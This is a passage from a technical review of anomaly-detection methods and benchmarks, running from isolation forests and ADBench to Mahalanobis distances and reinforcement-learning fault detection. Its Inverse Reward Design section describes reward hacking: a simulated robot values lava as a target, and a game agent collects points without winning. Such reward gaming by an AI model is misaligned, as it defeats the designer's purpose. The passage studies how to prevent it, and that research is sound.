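The same weakness affects simpler data. In a single round cluster centred on (0, 0), the points (4, 0) and (3, 3) are about equally far out, but an isolation forest gives (4, 0) a longer path and rates it as more normal because one of its values is typical. When Hariri and colleagues scattered points around a sine wave, the forest treated the data as one rectangular block. A point between two peaks of the wave got a low anomaly score, and it would also pass a range check.

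### Tilted cuts

The *extended isolation forest* replaces the cut on one feature with a cut at a random angle. The algorithm draws a random direction n and a random point p, and sends a state x to the left branch if

(x − p) · n ≤ 0

The method draws a point p from the box spanned by the ranges of the states in the branch, so a tilted cut through p can pass through an empty corner of the box. Suppose the two clusters are very tight and the cut is perpendicular to the direction in which x + y increases. Both clusters have a sum of 10, while the ghosts at (0, 0) and (10, 10) have sums of 0 and 20. Half of the points in the box have a sum below 10, and a first cut through any of them separates (0, 0) from all the training states. A first cut through a point in the other half separates (10, 10) from them.

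Tilted cuts removed the ghost clusters from the anomaly score map. Hariri and colleagues also trained both forests on 2,000 points and added 200 anomalies. Compared with the standard forest, tilted cuts raised the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.999 for the two clusters and from 0.81 to 0.92 for the sine wave.

They also reported the area under the *precision-recall curve*, roughly the share of true anomalies among the flagged states, averaged over thresholds. For the two clusters, this rose from 0.30 to 0.997; random scores would give 0.09. At 0.30, most of the standard forest's alarms would have been false. Computation time hardly changed.

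Random angles treat all directions alike, but an engineer may care more about some than others. Donhauzer (2026), in *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities*, draws the cut directions from a normal distribution with a covariance matrix A that the user chooses. The sensitivity of the forest to deviations in a direction n of length 1 is defined as

α(n) = √(nᵀAn)

with A scaled so that the highest sensitivity is 1. For the pump, suppose speed and pressure are rescaled to the same units, and let A have 0.52 on its diagonal and −0.48 elsewhere. The forest then has a sensitivity of 1 to the difference between speed and pressure, which a leak changes, and only 0.2 to their sum, which changes whenever the pump speeds up.

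To adjust the weights, the engineer has to know in advance which combination matters, and the adjustment has less effect as features are added. Donhauzer points out that a random direction in many dimensions is nearly at right angles to every axis. With 100 features, the typical cosine of the angle to any one axis is about 0.10, and doubling that feature's weight raises it only to about 0.20. Users can instead restrict each cut to a few features. But if each cut uses two of 50 features chosen at random, a particular pair is chosen on average only once in 1,225 cuts.

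### Removing the dependence from real data

Two simulated clusters are a simple test. In *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*, Steinbuss and Böhm (2020) instead start from real datasets and plant anomalies that differ from ordinary states only in how their features depend on each other.

In one experiment, researchers keep the ordinary states of a dataset and discard its labelled anomalies, whose type is unknown. They estimate each feature's marginal distribution and fit a vine copula, which builds the dependence between features from pairs. They then sample new ordinary states from this model. To create *dependency anomalies*, they keep the marginal distributions but set the copula to independence, so each feature's value is plausible by itself but unrelated to the others.

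Because the researchers know both distributions, they can work out the best possible detector. The marginal distributions are the same for planted and ordinary states, so they cancel when one density is divided by the other:

density if planted / density if ordinary = 1/c

Only the copula density c helps distinguish planted states from ordinary ones. Range checks on single features cannot distinguish them, because each feature's planted values fall outside its training range exactly as often as its ordinary values.

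Steinbuss and Böhm generated data from 19 real datasets, with 5% anomalies, and compared four detectors. The local outlier factor with five neighbours was best at finding dependency anomalies. The isolation forest, the local outlier factor with 100 neighbours and a nearest-neighbour score with 100 neighbours all did little better than random guessing on precision and recall. Dependency anomalies can lie just outside a narrow band of ordinary states, and a neighbourhood of 100 states may be too wide to reveal the gap.

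### Detectors compared on four types of anomaly

Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, extended this approach to 47 datasets and four types of planted anomaly:

- Dependency anomalies, which they generate as Steinbuss and Böhm do.
- Local anomalies come from a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the data, with every covariance matrix multiplied by 5. They are centred on the ordinary clusters but spread 2.2 times as widely.
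- Clustered anomalies come from the same kind of mixture, with the means multiplied by 5, so they form groups away from the ordinary data.
- Global anomalies have each feature drawn uniformly from a range about 10% wider than the original one.

Han and colleagues found that the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour did best on dependency anomalies, with the local outlier factor second. Even most methods trained on labelled anomalies did worse than the nearest-neighbour distance. The researchers suggest that a few labelled examples cannot represent all the ways such anomalies vary.

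Kar, Bordoloi and colleagues (2026) reran the tests on 46 datasets and published the average AUROC of their own detector and 13 existing ones in *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement*. The last column below is calculated from their averages over all four types.

| Detector | How it uses the features | Dependency | Clustered | Global and local, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram score (HBOS) | one at a time | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
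| COPOD | one at a time | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| ECOD | one at a time | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Isolation forest | one per cut | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| One-class support vector machine | jointly | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Principal components | jointly | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| LODA (random projections) | jointly | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DAGMM (neural network) | jointly | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Kar and colleagues' method | jointly | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
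| Distance to clusters (CBLOF) | jointly | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Local outlier factor | jointly | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Connectivity-based outlier factor | jointly | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Subspace outlier detection | jointly | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | jointly | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

On dependency anomalies, the three methods that score features one at a time reach about 0.60, while the four neighbour-based methods at the bottom of the table reach 0.88 to 0.90. The isolation forest falls between the two groups, as expected of a method that can combine features but gives falsely low anomaly scores to some empty regions ("ghosts").

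Results for the one-class support vector machine and the principal components method show that using all features together is not enough to find dependency anomalies. The principal components result is odd because Han and colleagues describe the method as scoring how badly a few components reconstruct a state, and that error should grow when a linear relationship breaks. The default settings may partly explain the result.

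The ranking of the methods nearly reverses on clustered anomalies. The per-feature methods do very well because multiplying the means by 5 usually produces unfamiliar single values. The local outlier factor does worse than chance because the planted states are one another's neighbours, so they look as crowded as the points around them. An engineer who expects both kinds of novelty would do better using both a fast per-feature check and a neighbour-based detector than either alone.

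Kar and colleagues' own method moves each state in small steps towards a weighted average of its 100 nearest neighbours and uses the total distance moved as the score. It had the highest average AUROC over the four anomaly types, 0.92 against 0.91 for the nearest-neighbour distance, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tuning its settings for dependency anomalies raised its AUROC on them from 0.83 to 0.88, but the nearest-neighbour distance scored higher without tuning.

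### Why the per-feature methods score above chance

The per-feature method scores 0.1 above the 0.5 one might expect if each feature's values have the same distribution in planted and ordinary states. An extreme example helps explain the difference.

Suppose all d features are copies of one another, and a method adds up their tail scores, as ECOD does. For an ordinary state, all d scores are equal, so the total is d times a single random score. For a planted state, the total is the sum of d independent scores. These scores have an exponential distribution, and the probability that the planted state gets the higher total works out as

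AUROC = 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d

The probability that a planted state has a higher total score than an ordinary state is 0.56 for two features and 0.61 for ten, and it approaches 0.63 as features are added. Ordinary states are either central on every feature or extreme on every feature, and most are fairly central. A planted state mixes central and extreme values, so its total is usually moderate, which is higher than the totals of more than half of the ordinary states.

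But the highest totals belong to ordinary states that are extreme on every feature, so a per-feature method with a strict threshold would flag those before the anomalies. Kar and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They selected as many top-scoring states as there were anomalies and measured what share of them were anomalies. For dependency anomalies, the share was 10% for ECOD, 11% for the histogram score, 24% for the isolation forest and 56% for the nearest-neighbour distance. The original datasets average about 12% anomalies, so if the planted ones were equally common, picking states at random would have done about as well as ECOD.

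### Planted states that look ordinary

A planted state can have an ordinary combination of values by chance, but this happens less often when the features are strongly dependent in the ordinary data. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.5, about 96% of planted states fall inside the ellipse that holds 99% of ordinary ones. With a correlation of 0.9, the figure is about 65%. For ten such features, it is the 1.4% calculated earlier.

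Some planted states fall where ordinary states are common. No detector can reliably find these, but the AUROC still counts them as anomalies. An average AUROC of 0.90 may therefore be close to the best possible result on one dataset and far below it on another. Kar and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.12 across results for the nearest-neighbour distance. Steinbuss and Böhm provide a benchmark for each dataset by also scoring the ideal detector, which uses the known densities of both ordinary and planted states.

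Dependency anomalies of this type also remove all dependence between features, whereas a real fault may only change the relationship between them. In a leaking pump, for example, pressure may still rise with speed, but less steeply. Steinbuss and Böhm acknowledge that features can depend on each other in infinitely many ways, so there are infinitely many kinds of dependency anomaly.

The vine copula that generates the data also limits what the experiments can test. Steinbuss and Böhm suggest leaving out detectors based on vine copulas because they would have an unfair advantage. Kar and colleagues' comparison includes no vine, Mahalanobis distance or data depth, so it doesn't show how those methods compare with nearest neighbours. Fitting vines is also slow with many features. Steinbuss and Böhm dropped two datasets, with 166 and 53 features, to save time, and Han and colleagues left out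 ten image and text datasets partly for the same reason.

ADBench also differs from ordinary monitoring in that its training data contain anomalies in the same proportion as its test data. An engineer who monitors a pump would normally try to train the detector on fault-free data, which should make anomalies easier to find.

### "Global" anomalies inside the box

Many of ADBench's global anomalies would pass a range check, although the label "global" suggests values far outside the familiar range. If a feature's range includes zero and values are drawn from a range 10% wider, 1/1.1, or 91%, of the values fall within the original limits. The chance that all features are within their limits is 62% for five features, 39% for ten and 15% for 20.

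Global anomalies inside the box are jointly novel if they fall in its empty part, but they are easier to detect than dependency anomalies. Suppose a feature has a bell-shaped distribution and its training range extends 3.5 standard deviations either side of the mean. About half of the values drawn uniformly from the widened range are more than two standard deviations from the mean, compared with 5% of ordinary values. A method that adds up tail scores will detect several such values together, even though each one passes a range check. Its success on global anomalies is therefore no evidence that it can detect broken dependence between features.

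### Resemblance to real anomalies

Steinbuss and Böhm tested how realistic their generated data were. They trained a classifier to separate ordinary states from anomalies, replaced part of its training data with generated states, and always tested it on real ones. The classifier did almost as well when the ordinary states were replaced, at least when the generator was a vine copula or a mixture of normal distributions, but its performance dropped considerably when planted anomalies replaced the real ones.

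They do not regard this as a failure, since they wanted anomalies with one known property, and real anomalies have several unknown ones. But it means a detector's AUROC on planted anomalies does not predict its AUROC on a real machine. In their comparison, the isolation forest did badly on dependency anomalies but was among the best detectors on the original datasets. One likely reason is that many labelled anomalies in those datasets have unusual single values as well as unusual combinations.

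## Comparisons on real datasets

On planted dependency anomalies, per-feature detectors did little better than chance, while nearest neighbours did well. On anomalies from real data, the average gap between them was much smaller.

Han and colleagues also ran their 14 unsupervised detectors on 57 datasets with the original labels. The datasets cover areas such as disease diagnosis, fraud and speech, and ten of them are images or texts that a pretrained network turned into numbers. No detector was statistically better than the rest. The table gives average ranks calculated from Han and colleagues' AUROC results. A detector with random scores would average about 7.5.

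| Detector | How it uses the features | Average place among 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to clusters (CBLOF) | jointly | 5.2 |
| Isolation forest | one per cut | 5.2 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | jointly | 6.0 |
| ECOD | one at a time | 6.0 |
| COPOD | one at a time | 6.4 |
| Histogram score (HBOS) | one at a time | 6.7 |
| Local outlier factor | jointly | 8.3 |

On the real datasets, ECOD ties with nearest neighbours even though it cannot detect broken dependence between features. The local outlier factor, which was second best on planted dependency anomalies, comes last of these seven methods.

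### What the averages hide

On individual datasets the same detectors are often far apart. These are some of the AUROCs behind the averages:

| Dataset | Histogram score | COPOD | ECOD | k-th nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken vowels | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Letters | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Breast tumours | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Handwritten digits (pendigits) | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
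| Web traffic (http) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

In the vowel data, tail scores of single features are useless for finding the anomalies and neighbour distances are almost perfect, so most of the anomalies must be unusual combinations of values. The histogram score does somewhat better than the other two because it can also detect a value that falls in a gap within a feature's range. In the breast tumour data, single feature values are enough to identify the anomalies.

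At least one of the three per-feature methods reaches 0.9 on 17 of the 57 datasets. Nearest neighbours beats all three by more than 0.1 on seven datasets, and the best of the three beats nearest neighbours by that much on 13, although choosing the best after seeing the results favours the per-feature methods. On the satellite images of diseased trees, where projection depth found about half of the anomalies in other tests, none of the 14 detectors exceeds 0.54.

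The web traffic result probably has little to do with dependence. The full dataset contains 2,211 attacks, but only 72 are distinct. An attack with several exact copies has its nearest neighbours at distance zero, so it looks more ordinary than normal traffic. Han and colleagues tested this effect by repeating the anomalies in each dataset up to six times, which lowered the AUROC of the unsupervised detectors by a median of 16%.

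### Two groups of datasets

Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, compared 32 detectors on 52 datasets, many of which are also in ADBench. They averaged each detector's AUROC over a range of sensible settings, because users can't tune a detector without labels. The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour significantly outperformed 14 other detectors, the most of any detector tested.

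The earlier version of the comparison removed duplicate records. The final version, from 2024, kept them and added a 33rd detector, and the average AUROC of the k-th neighbour distance fell from 0.769 to 0.745. The extended isolation forest, which cuts the data at random angles, now came first with 0.770, followed by the Mahalanobis distance with a robust covariance estimate (MCD) at 0.762 and the standard isolation forest at 0.759. COPOD had 0.729, the histogram score 0.720 and ECOD 0.713.

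The tilted cuts added 0.011 to the standard forest's average, compared with 0.13 on Hariri and colleagues' two simulated clusters. Either few of the real anomalies fall in an isolation forest's ghost regions, or those that do make up a small part of the average.

Bouman and colleagues then grouped the datasets by which detectors did well on them, and found two groups. On the 17 datasets in the first group, the average distance to the nearest neighbours scored highest, at 0.737. The robust Mahalanobis distance scored 0.702 and the extended isolation forest 0.646, while COPOD ranked 24th of 33 and ECOD 29th. The per-feature methods did well on the second, larger group, where COPOD ranked third in the 2023 version, scoring 0.809 against 0.785 for the k-th neighbour distance.

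Bouman and colleagues call the first group "local" and the second "global", after the kinds of anomaly that the best detectors in each group are suited to find. This naming is somewhat circular, because the detectors' own scores define the groups. Two datasets built to contain local and global anomalies, respectively, did fall into the expected groups, which gives the names some support. But local anomalies are not the same as anomalies that break the dependence between features. They add that the split largely matches whether the normal data form several clusters or one, and that only targeted simulations could fully separate the two explanations.

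### Why the theory seems to fail

Per-feature detectors cannot detect joint novelty, as the mathematics shows and the planted anomalies confirm. Their high rankings on real datasets would make sense if many labelled anomalies had unusual values in single features. The 17 datasets on which a per-feature method reaches 0.9 support this directly. For the other datasets, the benchmark doesn't show whether this is true, because its labels mark a state as anomalous without giving the reason. Bouman and colleagues write that very little is known about which types of anomaly the common benchmark datasets contain.

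ECOD adds up tail scores across features, so it can flag a state that is within every range. A good result for ECOD therefore doesn't mean that a range check would do as well. None of the benchmarks in this section includes a plain range check.

Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of ADBench in *MacrOData*, inferring that most of its anomalies stand out on many features at once. They base this on three detectors that perform about equally well on it. The first uses the plain nearest-neighbour distance. The second is derived from a model of diffusing noise and ranks states exactly as the average squared distance to the nearest neighbours does. The third is a neural network trained only on artificial data, in which the outliers are normally distributed noise with inflated variances. All three suit anomalies that resemble such noise. The inference is plausible, but it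 rests on the detectors' scores and not on the anomalies' values.

A second explanation is that joint methods have to estimate more from the same data, and many datasets are small. Of Bouman and colleagues' 52 datasets, 14 have fewer than 1,000 states, and one has 80 states with 19 features. Joint methods certainly have this disadvantage, but how much it affects the rankings is conjecture, because none of these comparisons varies the number of training states while keeping the anomalies the same. There is also evidence against this explanation. The robust Mahalanobis distance ranked second, although it needs even more data than the ordinary version, and most of the datasets have fewer than 50 features, which keeps the extra estimation moderate.

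Contaminated training data may be a third reason. In both benchmarks the detectors learn from data that include the anomalies, and neighbour methods perform worse when anomalies resemble each other, as the web traffic data show.

### A larger benchmark

Ding and colleagues built a new collection partly to avoid these problems. They searched 627 million tables from the web for columns with entries such as "fraud" or "failure", inspected 2,907 candidates by hand and kept 790. They also required that a classifier trained on the labels could reach an AUROC of 0.6, which removes tables whose labels are unrelated to the features. The detectors train only on normal states.

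The results below are for the 690 publicly released datasets. Each detector's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, averaged over its settings.

| Detector | What it measures | Average place among 14 |
|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | learned from artificial datasets | 5.4 |
| Ensemble of normal mixtures (EGMM) | density | 5.8 |
| DTE-NP | average squared neighbour distance | 5.9 |
| TabPFN-OD | error in predicting each feature from the others | 6.1 |
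| One-class support vector machine | boundary around the data | 6.4 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | neighbour distance | 6.8 |
| Local outlier factor | relative density | 6.9 |
| Distance to clusters (CBLOF) | cluster distance | 8.0 |
| Isolation forest | random cuts on one feature at a time | 8.4 |

The isolation forest and the cluster distance, which tied for the best average rank in ADBench, rank below the other classical methods in the new benchmark. We would expect this if the new anomalies depend more on combinations of features. However, the new benchmark also uses clean training data and a different measure of success, so the type of anomaly may not be the main cause. Ding and colleagues left out ECOD, COPOD and the histogram score, which would have provided the clearest comparison.

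Of the detectors in the table, TabPFN-OD comes closest to testing dependence directly. It predicts each feature from the others, using a model that has seen only normal states, and averages the errors. For the leaking pump, it would predict a pressure above 5 bar from the speed, while the measured pressure is 2.4 bar. Its average rank was 1.6 on artificial datasets where Ding and colleagues had planted anomalies that break the dependence between features, and 6.1 on real anomalies. Its advantage is therefore smaller on real faults and frauds, though it still does better than most detectors.

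Even the best unsupervised detector did worse than the simple classifier with access to labels, so the labelled anomalies contain regularities that none of these scores captures well. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, a 2025 position paper, proposes a bigger change than adding datasets. It calls for separate test scenarios for different applications, from predictive maintenance to scientific discovery, because current benchmarks do not reflect how much anomalies differ between applications.

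### Chemists' tests of the box and its rivals

Chemists use a different criterion, based on a model's prediction errors. Their models predict a property of a molecule from a few numerical descriptors, and they call the region where they trust a model its *applicability domain*. A domain is good if the model's errors are larger outside it, so no one has to label any molecule as an anomaly.

In 2012, chemists compared ten definitions of the domain on two models of how strongly a substance accumulates in fish, each using five descriptors. They used two sets of test compounds, the first fairly similar to the training data and the second less so. For the distance methods, they set the limit at the 95th percentile of the training compounds' distances.

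The next table covers seven of the ten definitions for one of the models. "Extra error" is the typical error (root mean square) outside the domain minus that inside it, on a logarithmic scale where 1 means a factor of ten.

| Domain | Outside, set 1 (of 95) | Outside, set 2 (of 108) | Extra error, set 1 | Extra error, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box of ranges | 0 | 2 | – | 1.80 |
| Box along principal components | 2 | 3 | 0.37 | 1.53 |
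| Straight-line distance from centre | 7 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis distance from centre | 6 | 5 | −0.17 | 0.16 |
| Average distance to five neighbours | 7 | 11 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Convex hull | 22 | 31 | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| Kernel density | 29 | 46 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

The neighbour distance here is the sum of the differences on each descriptor. The two other neighbour distances in the comparison excluded similar numbers of compounds, between 6 and 13.

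The box excluded only two compounds, but both had very large errors. A range check can therefore be useful even if it misses a lot. Rotating the box to align with the principal components, so that it follows the correlations between descriptors, excluded two more compounds in the first set and one more in the second.

For the second set, the model's predictive fit, where 1 is perfect, was 0.62 over all compounds, 0.68 inside the box, 0.74 inside the neighbour limit and 0.77 where the kernel density was high enough. The density method achieved its small lead by rejecting 43% of the compounds, including many with accurate predictions, while the neighbour method rejected 10%. The hull did worse than the neighbour method even with only five descriptors, rejecting 29% of the compounds and reaching a fit of 0.72.

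The Mahalanobis distance, D, did worst. Compounds outside its limit had *smaller* errors than those inside for both models on the first set and for the second model on the second set. Chemists often use leverage instead, but it ranks compounds in the same order because, with n training compounds, it equals 1/n + D²/(n − 1).

With only five or six compounds outside the limit, one or two molecules can change the sign of the difference, so none of these rankings is firm. The chemists also chose the 95th percentile after trying several limits on the same test compounds, which makes the distance methods look a little better than they would on new ones. The results did clearly depend a lot on the test set. Almost every method separated good predictions from bad ones in the second set, but few did so in the first, where there was less novelty.

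Zeni and colleagues later reached the same conclusions about the convex hull and nearest neighbours in their work on atomic simulations. Current software such as scikit-fingerprints still offers the bounding box check.

### Mahalanobis distance on image features

Image classifiers turn a picture into a list of about a thousand numbers and use those numbers to choose a class. In 2018 Lee and colleagues proposed detecting unfamiliar pictures by using the Mahalanobis distance on these numbers. Their method uses a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes, and a picture's score is its distance to the nearest class mean.

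In 2021 Ren and colleagues introduced the *relative Mahalanobis distance*, which takes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and subtracts the picture's distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all training pictures. A picture that is unusual only in ways common to all classes then no longer gets a high score. Ren and colleagues designed the method to detect novel pictures that closely resemble familiar ones.

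Both versions work very well on some networks and badly on others. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced the difference to the assumption that every class has a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix. Under that assumption, the *length* of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared features) would hardly vary within a class. For example, the length for 1,024 independent standard normal features is about 32, give or take 0.7. In a network called SwinV2-B, the lengths varied much more than they would under the fitted distributions, within classes and between them.

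Müller and Hein also measured how far each class's variances deviate from the shared ones, averaged over all directions. The deviation was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for a network that had an unusually careful training recipe and on which the Mahalanobis distance was already known to work well.

Unequal lengths hurt detection because pictures with short feature vectors get small distances whether they are familiar or not. Plain pictures, such as a single colour, activate the network weakly and so have short vectors. On 17 tests with simple artificial pictures like these, the detector failed 5, 10 or 14 times, depending on the network. A test counted as a failure if the detector accepted more than 10% of the pictures as familiar.

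Their remedy is to divide every feature list by its length before computing anything, so that only its direction counts. The failures on the simple pictures dropped to zero for all three networks, and the deviation for SwinV2-B fell to 0.12. They then tested 44 networks on five collections of novel photographs, with the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar ones. The figures are the average share of novel pictures that the detector missed:

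| Detector | Without division by length | With division by length |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 38.9% |

The remedy helped the basic method on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were trained with the careful recipe, and their features were already close to normal. This is good evidence that the broken assumption caused many of the misses. A nearest-neighbour detector, which assumes no particular distribution, missed 48.9% on average, so a rough normal approximation can still work better than no distributional assumption.

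A shortage of data cannot explain the misses here, because the networks' training set has over a million pictures. With about a thousand features, estimating the covariance from that many pictures inflates ordinary distances by only about 0.1%. Dividing each feature vector by its length makes the normal distributions fit better, but over a third of the novel pictures still pass.

It also discards information. Rescaling the pump's readings in this way would preserve the ratio of pressure to speed, so the leak would still stand out. But 25,000 rpm at 60 bar would become identical to the ordinary state of 2,500 rpm at 6.0 bar, and only a range check on the original readings would catch the abnormal readings.

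## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Its actions also determine which states it encounters next, so it can reach combinations of values that nobody tested. Like the search that returned an impossible patient, the agent will seek out such a combination if its reward function gives that combination a high score.

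The simplest reward function is a weighted sum of *reward features*, quantities the designer expects to matter. For a robot that crosses a field, one feature might be 1 on grass and 0 elsewhere, with a negative weight to keep the robot off the grass.

### Two sensors that always agreed

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that has to reach a target on a grid of grass and dirt. In one condition, two sensors identify the terrain of each cell. Each sensor supplies three features, for grass, dirt and target; one is 1 and the others are 0.

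On the training map, both sensors are always right. The test map also contains lava, which covers about 5% of it. The first sensor reads lava as grass, and the second reads it as a target. A lava cell passes a range check because all six features have familiar values, but that pair of readings never occurred in training.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this condition "reward hacking", meaning that an agent collects reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. They compare it to a racing game in which points and winning are correlated until an agent finds a way to collect points without winning.

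Suppose a target cell is worth 1 and a grass cell −0.2, and the designer puts all the weight on the second sensor. A robot that takes these weights literally values lava at 1 and drives onto it when the lava is closer than the target. If the designer had put the same weights on the first sensor instead, the robot would have behaved the same way throughout training but would value lava at −0.2.

This reward function is additive, so the robot could safely extend it to the unseen pairing if it knew each sensor's separate effect. It cannot learn those effects from the training map because the two sensors always give matching readings there, just as the effects of speed and pressure could not be separated using the pump's table.

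### Inferring the weights and planning for the worst

Inverse reward design treats the designer's weights w̃ as evidence about the true weights w. It assumes that designers tend to choose weights that lead to good behaviour on the training map:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · wᵀφ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature total that a robot collects on the training map when it follows w̃. The number β expresses how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this around:

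P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums the exponential term over all weights the designer could have written down. Without it, the inference would favour weights that give every behaviour a high reward.

In the two-sensor example, both target features have the same total in φ̃ because they are equal on every training cell. The formula therefore depends only on the sum of the two target weights. Weights of 1 on either sensor and 0 on the other, 0.5 on each, or 3 on one and −2 on the other all fit the evidence equally well. The prior P(w) may still rule out extreme weights such as 3 and −2.

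Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible set of weights, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a finite sample of weights. The other treats the robot's behaviour on the training map as an expert demonstration and applies an existing method for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

The robot then needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Maximising the average reward would not help, because that is the same as planning with the average weights. If the average puts half the weight on each sensor, lava is worth 0.4 and still attracts the robot. Instead, the robot draws a sample of plausible weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and chooses the path that maximises

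Σ over steps t of min over i of wᵢᵀφ(sₜ)

where φ(sₜ) is the list of features of the cell at step t. The real target is worth 1 under all the plausible weights, but the worst case for lava is −0.2 or lower. So the robot goes to the cell on which both sensors agree.

Taking the worst case at each step was more robust than taking it once for the whole path, because a single sampled set of weights would then have to assign low rewards to every type of cell at once. The choice of zero point also matters, since adding a constant to every feature can change which path has the best worst case, even though it does not change which has the highest average reward. In preliminary tests, the method worked best when the zero point was the average of the training features.

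### What the robots did

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often robots entered lava on the test map. In the two-sensor condition, robots that used the inference entered it less often than robots that took the designer's weights literally.

A harder condition replaced the terrain features with 50 noisy numbers that depended on the type of terrain. The designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. The inference still kept robots away from lava, for which the designer had no feature. Both the inference and the literal reading did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as grass, dirt or target. The classifier could mistake lava for a target, which hurt the literal reading. The inference relied on behaviour planned with the classifier's labels, and a linear reward that matched this behaviour was harder to find because the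 labels are not a linear function of the 50 numbers.

The researchers point out that worst-case planning also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. They suggest that the robot ask its designer about uncertain cases. They also assume that the true reward is linear in the features. If the robot saw each terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue, probably no linear function of those colors would describe the terrain's value. The simple error model leaves out systematic mistakes that real designers may make.

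The robot is cautious because reward functions that match on the training map assign different values to lava. The method never measures how unusual a cell is, whereas a novelty detector has to identify a lava cell from its features alone.

### A Mahalanobis detector on the same cells

Suppose the three known terrains are equally common in training. The covariance matrix has no inverse, so the detector needs a pseudo-inverse or a ridge term. The squared Mahalanobis distances are:

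| Cell | First sensor (grass, dirt, target) | Second sensor (grass, dirt, target) | Pseudo-inverse | Ridge term of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.97 |
| Dirt | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.97 |
| Target | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1.97 |
| Lava | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 100.5 |

With the pseudo-inverse, lava looks more normal than any cell in the training data.

Each cell's deviation from the mean is the sum of a part that the sensors share and a part that differs between them. The squared length of the deviation is 4/3 for all four cells. For a training cell, the entire deviation is shared. The variance in the shared directions is 2/3, so the squared distance is (4/3)/(2/3) = 2.

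Lava's shared part is smaller because the average of its two readings is halfway between grass and target. This part has a squared length of 1/3, so it contributes (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5. The remaining squared length of 1 comes from disagreement between the readings, which had no variance in training. That disagreement contributes nothing with the pseudo-inverse, but 1/0.01 = 100 with the ridge term.

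In this example, lava ranks above the training cells with any positive ridge term, though only narrowly if the term is large. The pseudo-inverse fails only when the training data follow the rule perfectly. If the sensors had disagreed at random on 1% of training cells, lava would have a squared distance of about 200 with the pseudo-inverse.

A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this problem because every training cell has exact copies at distance zero, while lava is √2 away from the nearest training cell.

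### Faults planted in a lunar lander

An agent's experience also has an order in time, which gives detectors more information. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) compares eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft that has to land on the moon. The spacecraft's state has eight features: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for the rate of rotation, and two for whether each leg touches the ground. At each step, the agent fires one of three engines or none.

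Mittag and colleagues trained the detectors on 30 ordinary episodes of up to 500 steps. They then added each of nine types of anomaly to 20 further episodes. The anomalies began a third of the way through each episode. Some alter the recorded observations, for example by adding noise or setting features to zero. Others change the simulation while the agent is flying, such as by making an engine stick.

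The anomaly type closest to joint novelty is the *correlation break*, which shuffles the values of some features over time. Each feature keeps its marginal distribution, but its values no longer match those of the other features. A detector that summarises the last few steps found these anomalies with an AUROC of 0.999. However, shuffling also makes each shuffled feature jump from one step to the next, so a detector can detect the anomaly without comparing any two features.

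*Observation delay* was much harder to detect, and the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.697. The delay replaces each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. The lander was in that state a moment ago, so the values are familiar both individually and in combination. Two successive observations are also consistent with each other, because they come from the same part of the flight. Only the action doesn't match, because the record pairs an old state with the current engine command.

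That detector was PEDM, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It draws several possible next states from each of several neural networks, and its anomaly score is the smallest squared difference between any of them and the observed next state. PEDM was also best at finding a fault that distorts the lander's motion only while the main engine fires, but it scored just 0.636 on that fault.

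### What matched-time scoring corrects

These results would have looked better under a common evaluation method, which compares a detector's scores after the fault begins with its scores earlier in the same episode. But scores can rise during an ordinary flight, for example because the lander's motion becomes harder to predict near the ground, and this method counts that rise as a detection.

Matched-time scoring removes this error. It pairs each episode that has a fault with a fault-free episode that has the same random seed, and compares their scores only at the same step, such as step 300 in both.

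After the correction, average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539 for a detector that measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories diverge. The detector had scored 0.812 on fault-free episodes whose later part was falsely labelled as anomalous, so most of its apparent success came from drift.

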